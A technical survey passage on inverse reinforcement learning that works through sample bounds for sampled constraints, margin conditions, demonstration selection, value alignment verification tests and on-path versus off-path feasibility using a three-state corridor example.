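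Such cases cannot occur if neighbouring states have similar constraints and ρ covers every region of the state space. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives a limit on the worst violation and relates it to the probability of violation. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach and an Extension to a Class*, extend this work to more general spaces, including infinite-dimensional ones.

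The argument is short. Suppose that the amount by which a state falls short of its constraint changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If the worst state falls short by v, every state less than v/L away from it also falls short. Suppose too that ρ gives every ball of radius r a probability of at least g(r). The failing states then have a share of at least g(v/L). If we already know that their share is at most η, it follows that

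v ≤ L · g⁻¹(η),

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g.

When states are sampled uniformly from a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a ball of radius r has the smallest probability, r^D, when it is centred on a corner. The worst shortfall is therefore at most L · η^(1/D), where L is also the most that the shortfall can vary across the cube. With the 5,000 samples and 27 unknowns from above, this limit is 0.0092L in one dimension, 0.096L in two and 0.46L in six, where it excludes very little.

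Halving the permitted shortfall divides the permitted share η by 2^D. The sample size N is roughly proportional to 1/η, so it has to be about 2^D times larger. The table shows this for 27 unknowns and 99.9% confidence.

| Dimensions | Samples for a shortfall of at most 0.1L | Samples for at most 0.05L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 910 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 18,400 |
| 4 | 460,000 | 7.4 million |
| 6 | 46 million | 2.9 billion |

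Calafiore and Campi prefer random sampling to a regular grid because the number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension of the sampled space, while the number of grid points grows exponentially with it. This advantage holds when the goal is to limit the share of states that violate the constraints. It disappears when the goal is to limit the worst violation, because random sampling and a grid with a safety margin then both need exponentially many points.

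The continuity assumption can also fail for the margins. Where the expert switches between two actions, those actions swap places in the comparison. Under a wrong reward, the margin can therefore jump from 1 to −1 between neighbouring states, even if all values vary smoothly.

### A guarantee for continuous states and actions

Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid these jumps by treating the value function as a separate unknown with smooth features of its own. Their method looks for a reward R(s, a), which may depend on the action, and a proposed value function U(s). For each state and action, the gap

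G(s, a) = U(s) − R(s, a) − γE[U(s′)]

is the amount by which the proposed value exceeds the action's yield. The two conditions described earlier require G to be at least −ε for every state and action, and the discounted total of G along the expert's path to be at most ε.

With ε = 0, these conditions prove that the expert is optimal from the starting distribution ν. If no gap is negative, no policy's return from ν can exceed the average of U over ν. Along the expert's path, the terms in U cancel from one step to the next, so the discounted total of the gaps equals that average minus the expert's return. If the total is zero, the expert's return equals the average, so no policy can have a higher return.

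For positive ε, raising U by ε/(1 − γ) in every state makes all gaps non-negative. The best possible return is then at most the average of U plus ε/(1 − γ), while the expert's return is at least the average of U minus ε. These bounds differ by ε times the factor (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) from the previous section.

In the corridor, the reward (0, 0, 1) and the expert's own values (0.5, 1, 2) give a gap of zero for going right in every state. For going left, the gaps are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, half of the three margins. They add up to 1.5, so the normalisation, which requires a sum of 1, rescales the reward to (0, 0, 2/3). In a continuous space, an integral over all states and actions replaces the sum, with equal weight everywhere. (Other weights would be possible, and the choice affects which reward the program selects.)

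The sampled program minimises ε over the reward weights, the value weights and ε itself. It keeps the condition on the expert's path and the normalisation unchanged, since each is a single constraint, but enforces the pointwise condition G ≥ −ε only at N randomly drawn state-action pairs. A limit θ on the size of the weights keeps the solution bounded.

Let ε_N be the smallest allowance that the sampled program finds, and let τ be an extra tolerance that the user chooses. Kamoutsi and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 combines the scenario bound with the argument about balls. The number of unknowns is the number of reward features plus the number of value features plus one. The permitted share of violations is η = g(τ/L). If N is large enough for that share and a chance of failure δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the recovered reward satisfies both conditions everywhere with the allowance ε_N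 + τ. (Their sum runs to n instead of n − 1, which makes the required sample slightly larger than necessary.)

The constant L is known before the program runs. With n_R reward features and n_U value features, it is

L = θ√n_R · L_R + θ√n_U · L_U(1 + L_P),

where L_R and L_U are the steepest slopes of the features and L_P measures how quickly the distribution of the next state shifts as the state and action change. The theorem assumes bounded state and action spaces, finite slopes and a constant function among the value features. The dimension D now counts the coordinates of the action as well as those of the state, so a robot arm with six state variables and three motors has D = 9.

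Theorem 4.1 also assumes that the expert's policy and the transition probabilities are known. Theorem 4.2 replaces them with data: m recorded expert trajectories of limited length, n₀ draws from the starting distribution, and k simulated next states for each of the N sampled pairs. The learner needs a simulator it can start from any state and action, but it cannot ask the expert for further demonstrations. The required m, n₀ and k grow with 1/τ², so halving the tolerance τ quadruples each, on top of the growth in N. The required number of trajectories also includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

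The proof works through the errors from the expert trajectories, the starting states and the sampled constraints, but not the error from estimating the next states, which depends on k. That part of the theorem is therefore less well supported.

### The linear-quadratic experiment

Kamoutsi and colleagues test the method on a control problem with one state x and one action a, both between −10 and 10. The next state is −1.5x + a plus random noise, so without control the state would swing ever further from zero. The true reward is −(x² + a²), which is higher when x and a are closer to zero, and the discount factor is 0.99. The value function has three features (1, x and x²), and the reward has nine, each the product of one of 1, x and x² and one of 1, a and a². The weights on these 12 features, together with ε, make 13 unknowns.

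They drew the sampled pairs uniformly and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. As N grew, a larger fraction of the runs produced a reward that met the standard of Theorem 4.1. The expert's return under the learned reward also moved closer to the best possible return under that reward. (The written account states that success becomes more likely as the tolerance τ shrinks, but for a given sample a smaller tolerance can only make the standard harder to meet.)

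The average ε_N rose with the sample size, as the theory predicts, since adding constraints can raise the minimum but cannot lower it. A small ε_N from a small sample is weak evidence of a good fit, because the sample may leave out constraints that the reward violates.

The theorem requires far more samples than the experiment, run on a single workstation, needed, and Kamoutsi and colleagues describe the gap as significant. A useful tolerance for this problem has to be well below 0.25, because the zero reward satisfies the normalisation and both conditions with ε = 0.25 if the proposed value is 0.25 in every state. With the paper's slopes for the reward and the transitions, a slope of 20 for x², and the smallest θ that the theorem permits, even a tolerance of 0.25 at 95% confidence requires about 90 trillion samples.

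Much of this gap comes from worst-case assumptions. The theorem allows for the largest permitted weights, the steepest permitted features and a violation in the corner of the square, where the fewest samples fall. The experiment was not set up to include any of these, and its features could express the true reward exactly. Its success is good evidence that the theorem is pessimistic for smooth problems in two dimensions, but the experiment did not test how the required sample size grows with the dimension.

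In a second experiment, the program estimated the transitions from simulated next states, with the same value for m, n₀ and k. To reach a given success rate, it needed many more sampled pairs than the version with known transitions, but again less data than the theorem required.

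## Can a finite set of chosen states settle the matter for all states?

In the corridor, checking states 1 and 3 is equivalent to checking all three, because m2 = m1 + m3 for every reward. Both states are necessary, because the reward (0, 2, 1) has a negative margin only in state 3, and (0, −2, 1) only in state 1. In an infinite state space, whether checking a few well-chosen states can replace checking all of them depends on the shape of the feasible set obtained by checking every state. If that set has finitely many flat sides, a few states are usually enough. If its boundary is curved, no finite set of states is enough, and a method has to impose a stronger condition than a non-negative margin in the states it checks.

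### Redundant constraints and curved boundaries

A constraint is redundant if the others already imply it. By Farkas' lemma, a constraint follows from a finite set of others exactly when its vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of theirs. A linear program can test this by minimising the constraint's margin subject to the others. If the margin cannot fall below zero, the constraint is redundant.

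*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with six cells in two rows of three. The top-left cell ends the task, the top-middle cell is grey and the others are white. The reward has one weight for white cells, w_0, and one for grey cells, w_1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Five cells with three rival actions each give 15 constraints, but two of them imply the rest:

−w_0 ≥ 0 and 2.539w_0 − w_1 ≥ 0.

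The number 2.539 is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³. It comes from the top-right cell, where the expert takes the long way around the grey cell instead of crossing it.

Infinitely many constraints can shrink in the same way. Suppose the states are the numbers s from 0 to 1. In state s, the expert's action leads to a place with features (1, s), where the agent stays forever, and the only rival action leads to a place where both features are zero. Up to a positive factor, the margin is w_1 + w_2s. A straight line that is non-negative at both ends is non-negative in between, so states 0 and 1 settle the matter for all the others. (If s could come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 without reaching them, the feasible set would be the same, but no finite set of states would determine it, because the two decisive constraints would be missing.)

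If we add a third feature, s², the margin becomes w_1 + w_2s + w_3s², and no finite set of checked states is enough. Suppose S0 consists of the eleven states 0, 0.1, …, 1. The weights (0.3005, −1.1, 1) give the margin (s − 0.55)² − 0.002, which is at least 0.0005 in every checked state but −0.002 at s = 0.55. For any other finite set, a similar reward has a negative margin only between two neighbouring checked states. The feasible set has a curved boundary, like the round cone from the circle of decision states.

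However, the violation cannot be large. If w_3 is at most 1 and the margin is non-negative at points spaced h apart, the margin cannot fall below −h²/4 between them, which is −0.0025 here. Requiring a margin of at least 0.0025 in the eleven checked states therefore guarantees a non-negative margin everywhere. But this requirement also rejects some correct rewards, such as (0.25, −1, 1), whose margin (s − 0.5)² is zero at s = 0.5.

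### A strict margin against estimation errors

For problems with finitely many states, Komanduru and Honorio require every margin to be at least 1, which protects against errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Their program minimises the sum of the absolute values of the rewards under that constraint. In the corridor it returns (−0.5, 0, 1), with margins of 1, 2 and 1. Adding 0.5 to each reward and dividing by 1.5 gives (0, 1/3, 1), the same reward as the max-min program.

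The difficulty of a problem depends on a number β, the highest value the smallest margin can reach among all rewards whose absolute values sum to 1. In the corridor, the absolute values sum to 1.5 when the smallest margin is 1, so β is 2/3.

Suppose each estimated entry of the constraint vectors is off by at most ε, and let T be the sum of absolute values that the program returns. The true margins are then at least 1 − εT. Scaling up the best reward shows that T is at most 1/(β − ε), so every true margin is positive if ε is below β/2. In the corridor, this means errors must be below 1/3. A user who does not know β can run the program and check whether T is below 1/ε, which also guarantees positive margins.

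For n states, k actions and a chance of failure δ, a sufficient number of samples for estimating the transitions is

(64/(pβ²)) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · ln(4nk/δ).

This grows roughly as n² log(nk). The number p is a lower limit on the probability of reaching each state from the start in one step, so the theorem does not cover the corridor, where state 3 is two steps from state 1. The discount factor also has a large effect, since 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is about 1.5 for γ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, but 10,000 for γ = 0.9.

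Komanduru and Honorio tested the program on random problems with five states and five actions, and with seven of each. It found a correct reward in almost every trial once the number of samples was on the order of n² log(nk)/β². Ng and Russell's linear program, which only requires non-negative margins, did much worse on the same estimates. One likely reason is that small errors can make a zero margin negative. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that the required number of samples grows at least as fast as n log n, which leaves a gap of about a factor of n between the two rates.

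### From grid points to the states between them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) extends this idea to a state space consisting of all the numbers from −1 to 1. The learner knows the expert's policy but not the transition probabilities. It can try any action in any state and observe the next state.

They write the probability density of moving from s to s′ under action a as

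P_a(s′ | s) = Σ φ_i(s′) Z_a(i, j) φ_j(s), summed over all i and j.

The φ_i are fixed orthonormal functions, such as suitably scaled sines and cosines: the product of two different ones integrates to zero, and the square of each integrates to one. This makes the infinite table Z_a behave like the transition table of a finite problem, because taking one action after another corresponds to multiplying their tables. The reward is a weighted sum of the same functions, with weights w. That restriction does not exclude any behaviour, since the rest of the reward would have no effect on expected future rewards. If Z_1 is the table for the expert's action, the expert's margin over a rival action a in state s is

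w · F_aφ(s), where F_a = Σ γ^r Z_1^r (Z_1 − Z_a), summed over r = 0, 1, 2, ….

This is the continuous counterpart of Ng and Russell's condition.

The algorithm draws random states, observes a next state for each action, and estimates the first k rows and columns of each table from averages of φ_i(s′)φ_j(s). It computes F_a from these estimates. It places ⌈2/c⌉ grid points so that every state is within c of one of them. Finally, it solves a linear program that minimises the sum of the absolute weights while requiring an estimated margin of at least 1 over every rival action at every grid point.

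Minimising the weights limits how steeply the margin can fall between grid points. Let ρ be the steepest possible slope when the absolute weights sum to 1, and let ε now be the error in F_a. If the absolute weights of the solution sum to T, the true margin in any state is at least 1 − (ε + cρ)T. As before, T is at most 1/(β − ε), so every margin is positive if

2ε + cρ < β.

If the transitions are known exactly, c must be smaller than β/ρ, which takes more than 2ρ/β grid points. If they have to be estimated, the required number of samples is proportional to k² log(k/δ)/(β − cρ)², with everything else fixed.

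The full theorem also requires the absolute values in each row of every table Z_a to sum to at most some number Δ below 1/(2γ). If one of the functions is constant, as with sines and cosines, Δ is at least 1 because probabilities sum to one, so the theorem only covers discount factors below 0.5. Dexter and colleagues derive their conditions for sines and cosines from a bound on a sixth derivative of the transition density. This derivative carries no information about terms that involve the constant function, so those terms need a separate bound.

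The experiment used random polynomial transitions, three actions, a discount factor of 0.7 and c = 0.05, which gives 40 grid points and 80 constraints. Over 240 trials, the failure rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of samples divided by k², as the theorem predicts. But Δ was 1.45, about twice the theorem's limit of 0.71, so the result suggests the method also works outside the theorem's conditions.

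Requiring β to be positive is a more serious restriction, because the method then has no solution if the expert is necessarily indifferent at a switching point. The method suits experts with a clear preference in every state.

With 40 points per dimension, the grid has 1,600 points in two dimensions and about 4.1 billion in six. Dexter and colleagues consider this growth unavoidable without further assumptions, since even a finite problem with |S| values per coordinate has |S|^d states in d dimensions. If the coordinates move independently given the action, one can solve a separate problem for each and add up the rewards. The margins also add up, and six coordinates need only 240 grid points. However, the same action must be best in each separate problem. A driver who brakes only when the car is both fast and close to an obstacle does not meet this condition, because neither speed nor distance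 alone determines the action.

### Adding the worst state and solving again

A method can also use constraint generation to choose which states to check. It solves the problem for a small S0, searches all states for the one with the smallest margin under the resulting reward, adds that state to S0 and solves again.

The corridor with features A (2 in state 2) and B (1 in state 3) shows how this works for the max-min program. As before, S0 = {1} gives the rewards (0, 2, 1), with a margin of 1.5 in state 1 but −1 in state 3. After adding state 3, the program returns (0, 1/3, 1), with a margin of 2/3 in both checked states. The margin in state 2 is larger than 2/3, so the search can stop without adding that state.

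Each round gives two bounds on the best smallest margin that any permitted reward can achieve over all states. The program's optimum is an upper bound, because the program omits some constraints. The current reward's smallest margin over all states is a lower bound, because this reward achieves it. In the example, the bounds are 1.5 and −1 in the first round and meet at 2/3 in the second.

If the state space is closed and bounded and the margins vary continuously, Helly's theorem implies that some set of d + 1 states gives the same best smallest margin as all states together, where d is the number of weights. For the 26 mountain-car features, that is 27 states. These states do not determine the whole feasible set, which may have a curved boundary. The procedure may add many other states before it finds them, and in a continuous space it may only approach the optimum.

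The search for the worst state takes the most computation. On the mountain-car grid, one round takes about 750,000 multiplications (14,400 cells, two rival actions and 26 features) once the constraint vectors are available, which a computer does almost instantly. In a continuous space, the margin may have many local minima, and a local search can find a violation but cannot prove that none exists. Dexter and colleagues considered bounding the minimum directly from the series for the margin. They chose a grid because simple bounds are too loose and tighter ones require a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation. If only a limit on the slope is known, proving that no violation exists can take as many evaluations as a grid.

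### Choosing states to teach a reward

When someone already knows the reward, the same constraints show which demonstrations would teach it most efficiently. Brown and Niekum's method for this, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, computes the constraints of the optimal policy, removes the redundant ones and generates a candidate demonstration from each possible starting state. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most constraints not yet covered. In the six-cell example, one demonstration from the top-right cell is enough. A demonstration that starts elsewhere may not rule out that grey cells are no worse than white ones.

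Brown and Niekum compared methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state and action. The alternatives included choosing demonstrations at random and an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations that shrink the estimated volume of the feasible set.

| Method | Demonstrations | States with a wrong action afterwards | Seconds |
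|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| Set cover, keeping redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.0 |
| Volume, with 10 million sample points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |

The volume method stops too early when the demonstrations include two equally good actions in one state. The feasible set then becomes flat and its volume drops to zero, even though many different rewards remain.

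Brown and Niekum's greedy set-cover method can choose more demonstrations than necessary to cover all the constraints, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. They state that it comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest set, but that factor applies to covering as many constraints as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. In continuous spaces, the method uses a sample of starting states, so it covers only the constraints from that sample.

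A learner that doesn't know the reward can't use this method, but it can choose in which states to ask the expert for a demonstration. Brown and Niekum used set cover as a benchmark for three such strategies on 100 random grids with ten features. Asking where the expert's action was most uncertain ended up no better than asking at random. Uncertainty about an action is a poor guide because it can be high where the choice hardly matters. Asking where the currently favoured action had the highest 95th-percentile loss over the rewards that were still plausible came close to the benchmark.

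Later work has applied the idea to other learners. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) teaches a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward, and turns an infinite set-cover problem over the learner's possible weights into a finite one. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects demonstrations that help people predict a robot's behaviour. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) adds tests, feedback and remedial tests, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) continues this line of work. The methods for teaching people assume that human reasoning roughly resembles inverse reinforcement learning.

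### Testing an agent with a few questions

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask how few questions are needed to verify that a robot's policy is optimal for a human's reward from every state. They assume that the robot's policy is optimal for some reward of its own, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features.

A robot whose reward lies in the feasible set of the human's optimal policy can still act suboptimally for the human. If the human's reward in the corridor is (0, 0, 1), a robot with the reward (0, 1, 1) is indifferent in state 3 and may move back and forth between states 3 and 2. This behaviour is worth 4/3 to the human instead of the optimal 2. Brown and Niekum overlooked such ties when they claimed that any non-constant reward in the feasible set leads to optimal behaviour.

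The test therefore uses strict inequalities. In every state, each action that is optimal for the human must have a higher value under the robot's reward than each action that is not, assuming the agent then follows the human's optimal policy. If they all hold, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. Brown and colleagues call the set of rewards that satisfy these inequalities the aligned reward polytope, and remove redundant inequalities to shorten the test.

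In the corridor, two questions are enough. The first is whether the robot prefers staying in state 3 to stepping to state 2 and back, which gives the sign of m3. The second is whether, starting from state 1, it prefers going right immediately to waiting one step first, which gives the sign of m1. If m1 and m3 are both positive, so is m2, and going right everywhere is the robot's only optimal policy.

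Asking the robot what it would do in states 1 and 3 is a weaker test. A robot with a constant reward is rational whatever it does, so it may pass by going right in states 1 and 3 but go left in state 2 and never reach state 3 from there. If we don't assume the robot is rational, no finite number of observed actions can rule out every unsuitable policy. A robot that picks left or right at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten such questions.

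Brown and colleagues tested several kinds of questions on random grids with misaligned robots. Asking for the reward weights or for preferences between paths gave perfect accuracy, as the theory predicts. When the tester could only ask for actions, questions chosen by set cover nearly always gave the right verdict. Asking only in the states behind the non-redundant inequalities took fewer questions but let more misaligned robots pass. A third method asked in every state where the choice of action mattered greatly to the human. It needed more questions on larger grids, even with the same number of features, because many of these states tested the same thing.

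In a driving simulation with continuous states, the researchers built the test from a simulated human's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions originally put to the simulated human. But here a robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the human on a larger pool of over 1,000 questions, not if it behaved optimally from every state. In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of robots chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers judged whether each robot was aligned from one trajectory, which they say is unjustified.

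Learned policies are also checked in other ways. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) discusses the driving-test idea but checks its robot by measuring how far the robot's path deviates from a human demonstration. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finite behavioural tests give no information about behaviour outside the tested domain. The corridor test avoids this limitation only because rationality and shared features connect the robot's answers to its behaviour elsewhere.

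Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions are enough to test a robot for all environments with the same states and the same human reward, if the tester can design the test environments. In each test environment, the robot chooses between staying in its current state and taking a gamble between the human's best and worst states. The human would narrowly reject the gamble in one environment and narrowly accept it in the other. A robot that answers correctly in every state must have nearly the same reward as the human, up to scale and an added constant, unless its reward is constant. However, each answer is a complete policy, so in a continuous state space the robot must give actions for infinitely many states.

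## Is it enough to check the states the expert visits?

A candidate reward can have a positive margin in every state the expert visits and still make another policy better from the same starting state. This happens when the better policy passes through an off-path state, meaning a state the expert never reaches from the starting distribution ν. Checking every state is too strict if the expert only needs to be optimal from ν, because it rejects some rewards that meet this condition.

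Both faults already appear in the corridor if the expert starts in state 2. It moves to state 3 and stays there, so it spends half its discounted time in each of these states and never reaches state 1.

### Optimal from the start or from everywhere

Under the reward (6, 0, 10), the expert collects 10 starting from state 2. The best plan that begins by going left collects only 6, so the expert's policy is optimal from that state. It is not optimal from state 1, where an agent would collect 12 by staying and only 11 by going right, so m1 is −1.

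Recordings that begin in state 2 don't show what the expert would do in state 1. To require optimality from every state, we need to know what the expert would do in states it never reaches and have a reason to believe it would choose well there. A commuter who knows one route perfectly may be lost two streets away from it. Observed behaviour therefore supports only the weaker requirement, optimality from ν.

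Research on the feasible set began with the stronger condition. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) call a reward feasible only if no action has a positive advantage in any state. An action's advantage is the extra return from taking it once and then following the expert. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli's *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) apply the same condition in every state at every step for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

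The 2021 and 2023 papers assume a learner that can ask for the expert's action in any state, which makes the stronger requirement testable. It also takes many queries. For S states, A actions and H steps, Metelli and colleagues prove that estimating the feasible set to accuracy ε with confidence 1 − δ takes on the order of

H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε²

queries in the worst case. Doubling a large number of states roughly quadruples that.

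Kamoutsi and colleagues instead define feasibility by the expert's return from ν. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, do the same for finite problems. They argue that optimality in unreachable states is unnecessary for training an agent that will start where the expert started. An agent that starts elsewhere, or in a changed environment, may need optimality in those states. *Reward Compatibility* keeps this definition of feasibility and adds a measure of how compatible a reward is with the expert. Compatibility is higher when the expert's return from the start falls less far below the optimal return.

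### How every visited state can pass

With the reward (12, −20, 10) and start state 2 again, the margins in the two visited states are positive, m2 = 13 and m3 = 30. Yet the expert's return is −10, while always going left returns −8. Both policies receive −20 in the first step, but afterwards the expert receives 10 per step in state 3 and the other policy receives 12 per step in state 1.

By the one-step deviation principle, it is enough to test single departures from the expert's policy, but only if the test includes the states the expert doesn't visit. Here is what the agent collects from state 2 if it goes left some number of times and then follows the expert.

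| Moves to the left before following the expert | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 1 | −16.5 |
| 2 | −12.25 |
| 3 | −10.125 |
| 4 | −9.06 |
| no return to the expert's policy | −8 |

A single departure from the expert's actions lowers the return by 6.5, and three in a row still do not improve on the expert's plan, but four do. The proof of the principle starts by replacing the last departure with the expert's action. In this plan the last departure is in state 1, where going left is better than going right by 8.5. Replacing it lowers the return, so the proof fails at its first step.

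The margin in state 2 also depends on unobserved behaviour. Its value of 13 assumes that the expert would go right from state 1 and lose 20 a second time in state 2, which makes state 1 worth only 7. If the expert would stay in state 1, that state would be worth 24 and m2 would be −4. We can't use recordings from state 2 to determine which margin is correct.

Consider all policies that match the expert in the states the expert visits but may differ elsewhere. Lazzati and colleagues show that the expert is optimal from the start ν exactly when deviating once in a visited state, then following any of these policies, never gives a higher expected return than the expert's. In the corridor, this means testing state 2 twice, once for each action in state 1. The reward (12, −20, 10) fails when the agent stays in state 1. The reward (6, 0, 10) passes both tests, since going left from state 2 gives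 5.5 or 6 instead of 10.

Here are the three tests, written out for all rewards. The last column gives the share of reward directions that pass each test, after subtracting R1 from all three rewards as before.

| Test, with start 2 | Condition on the reward | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal from every state | R3 ≥ R2 and R2 + R3 ≥ 2R1 | 25% |
| Optimal from the start | R3 ≥ R2 and R3 ≥ R1 | 37.5% |
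| No negative margin in states 2 and 3 | R3 ≥ R2 and 3R3 ≥ 2R1 + R2 | 42.6% |

Each set contains the one above it. The second condition requires state 3 to have the highest reward, as we would expect of an expert that could move in either direction and settled there. Checking only the visited states never rejects a reward that satisfies this condition, so it is a relaxation, but about one in eight of the rewards it accepts are wrong. All the wrong ones give state 1 a higher reward than state 3. If the expert started in state 1, it would visit all three states, and the three tests would accept the same rewards.

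Testing the exact condition takes a lot of computation in large problems. With two actions and 20 off-path states, there are more than a million ways to continue off the path. Testing only the best continuation is enough, but which one is best depends on the candidate reward, and finding it requires solving a planning problem.

### Recordings that leave out the other actions

So far we have assumed that the learner knows where each action leads, but a learner with only a fixed set of recordings may not. It may have recordings of the expert and perhaps of a second policy that explores more, but these don't show what happens after an action that neither policy takes. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set then cannot be learned in general, even from infinitely many recordings.

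They propose learning two other sets of rewards. The inner set contains the rewards under which the expert is optimal from the start whatever effects the unseen actions have. The outer set contains those under which the expert is optimal from the start for at least one possible effect of these actions. The true feasible set lies between the two, and no tighter pair can be learned from the same data.

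The gap between the inner and outer sets can be wide. Suppose the expert starts in state 1 of the corridor, so that it visits every state, but nobody has seen what "left" does. "Left" might move the expert straight from state 1 to state 3. Under the reward (0, 0, 1), that would be better than walking through state 2, so this reward is not in the inner set, even though the expert is in fact optimal under it. The inner set contains only rewards with R2 = R3 ≥ R1, under which the expert collects the highest reward at every step after the first. The outer set contains every state reward, because "left" might do exactly the same as "right", so recordings of the expert alone can't rule out any state reward.

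If rewards may depend on the action, having only expert recordings restricts the inner set in another way. In each visited state, the expert's action must have at least as high an immediate reward as any other action. The shaped corridor reward from earlier, which pays 3 for going left from state 3 and 1 for staying, is therefore excluded, even though going right is the only optimal policy under it. Lazzati and colleagues object that this restriction brings the method close to copying the expert. Their simplest example of a reward that always qualifies gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, which contains no information about why the expert acts as it does.

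Knowing where the other actions lead removes the restriction. If we know the effect of another action in a visited state, and it differs from the effect of the expert's action, the inner set contains a reward function that gives the other action a higher immediate reward. The expert then gives up immediate reward for more reward later, as in the shaped corridor.

With finite data, the learner also has to estimate the effects of the actions it has seen. To allow for estimation errors, Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one, so that with high probability the true feasible set still lies between them. A user can then sort candidate rewards into those that are almost certainly feasible, almost certainly infeasible, or undetermined from the data. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using this as a sanity check on rewards from other methods, and they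 tried it with human-readable rewards on highway driving data.

The learner needs enough expert recordings to see each state the expert visits at least once, and this number doesn't depend on the desired accuracy ε. The number of recordings needed from the exploring policy grows with 1/ε², and PIRLO's guarantee also includes a term that grows with the sixth power of the number of steps.

### From violations to lost return

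The corridor examples show that a violation off the path may or may not matter from the start. An identity called the performance difference lemma gives its exact effect. It compares the expert with any rival policy that starts in the same state s0:

V′(s0) − V(s0) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ d′(s) A(s, a′(s)), summed over all states s.

V′ is the rival's value, V is the expert's, a′(s) is the rival's action, and A(s, a′(s)) is the advantage of that action over the expert's. The weight d′(s), the rival's visitation distribution, is the share of discounted time it spends in s.

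The teaching note *Performance Difference Lemma* derives the formula by recursion. The rival's lead over the expert from s0 equals the advantage of its first action plus γ times its expected lead from the next state. Applying the same equation repeatedly to the remaining lead shows that the total lead is the expected discounted sum of the advantages along the rival's path. Grouping this sum by state gives the formula.

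For the reward (12, −20, 10), the rival that always goes left spends half of its discounted time in state 2 and half in state 1. Its advantage is −6.5 in state 2 and 8.5 in state 1. The lemma gives

(0.5 · (−6.5) + 0.5 · 8.5)/0.5 = 2,

which is the difference between −8 and −10.

The weights come from the rival's path, so the expert's path is the wrong place to look for violations. Under the reward (6, 0, 10), the violation m1 = −1 does no harm because the best policy from state 2, like the expert's, never enters state 1, which gives the violation no weight.

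The lemma leads to a bound for any sampling distribution ρ. Let g(s) be the most that a single departure in state s can gain in total return, or zero if none pays. This is the violation measured in return, and it equals γ times the size of the negative margin. Take as the rival a policy that is optimal for the candidate reward. Its advantage in each state is at most g(s), so the expert's loss is at most

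(1/(1 − γ)) · Σ d′(s) g(s).

Now write d′(s) as ρ(s) times the ratio d′(s)/ρ(s), and replace every ratio by the largest one, C. The result is

expert's loss ≤ (C/(1 − γ)) · (average of g under ρ).

With equal weights on the three states, the average violation under (12, −20, 10) is 8.5/3, or about 2.8. The largest ratio is 0.5 divided by 1/3, or 1.5, so the bound is 8.5. The true loss is only 2, because the bound leaves out the 6.5 that the rival gives up in state 2 to reach state 1. If ρ is the expert's visitation distribution, the average violation is zero, but the ratio in state 1 is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

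For the reward (6, 0, 10), the expert's policy is optimal from the start state. Using the expert's own visitation distribution as ρ then gives a ratio of 1 and an average violation of 0, which proves that the expert loses nothing. The best ρ therefore depends on the candidate reward, which the method is still looking for.

One remedy is to choose ρ so that the ratio stays moderate for every rival policy. Starting from state 2 of the corridor, no policy can spend more than half of its discounted time in state 1, two thirds in state 2, or half in state 3. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on these states keep the ratio at or below 5/3 for every policy, and no other weights do better.

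This works less well when there are many places to go. In a hall with 1,000 rooms, where an agent can enter any room and stay there, every choice of ρ gives some room at most 0.1% of the weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rival that goes straight to that room spends 99% of its discounted time there. The ratio of that time to the room's weight is at least 990, so the bound on the loss is at least 99,000 times the average violation.

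Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty for agents that learn from a known reward. An agent that weights improvements by how often it currently visits each state can get stuck, because better actions in rarely visited states barely count, even when the agent needs those actions for a near-optimal return. In one example with two states, learning in the first state reduced the share of time the agent spent in the second from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, and progress almost stopped. They propose restarting the agent from a more even distribution over states.

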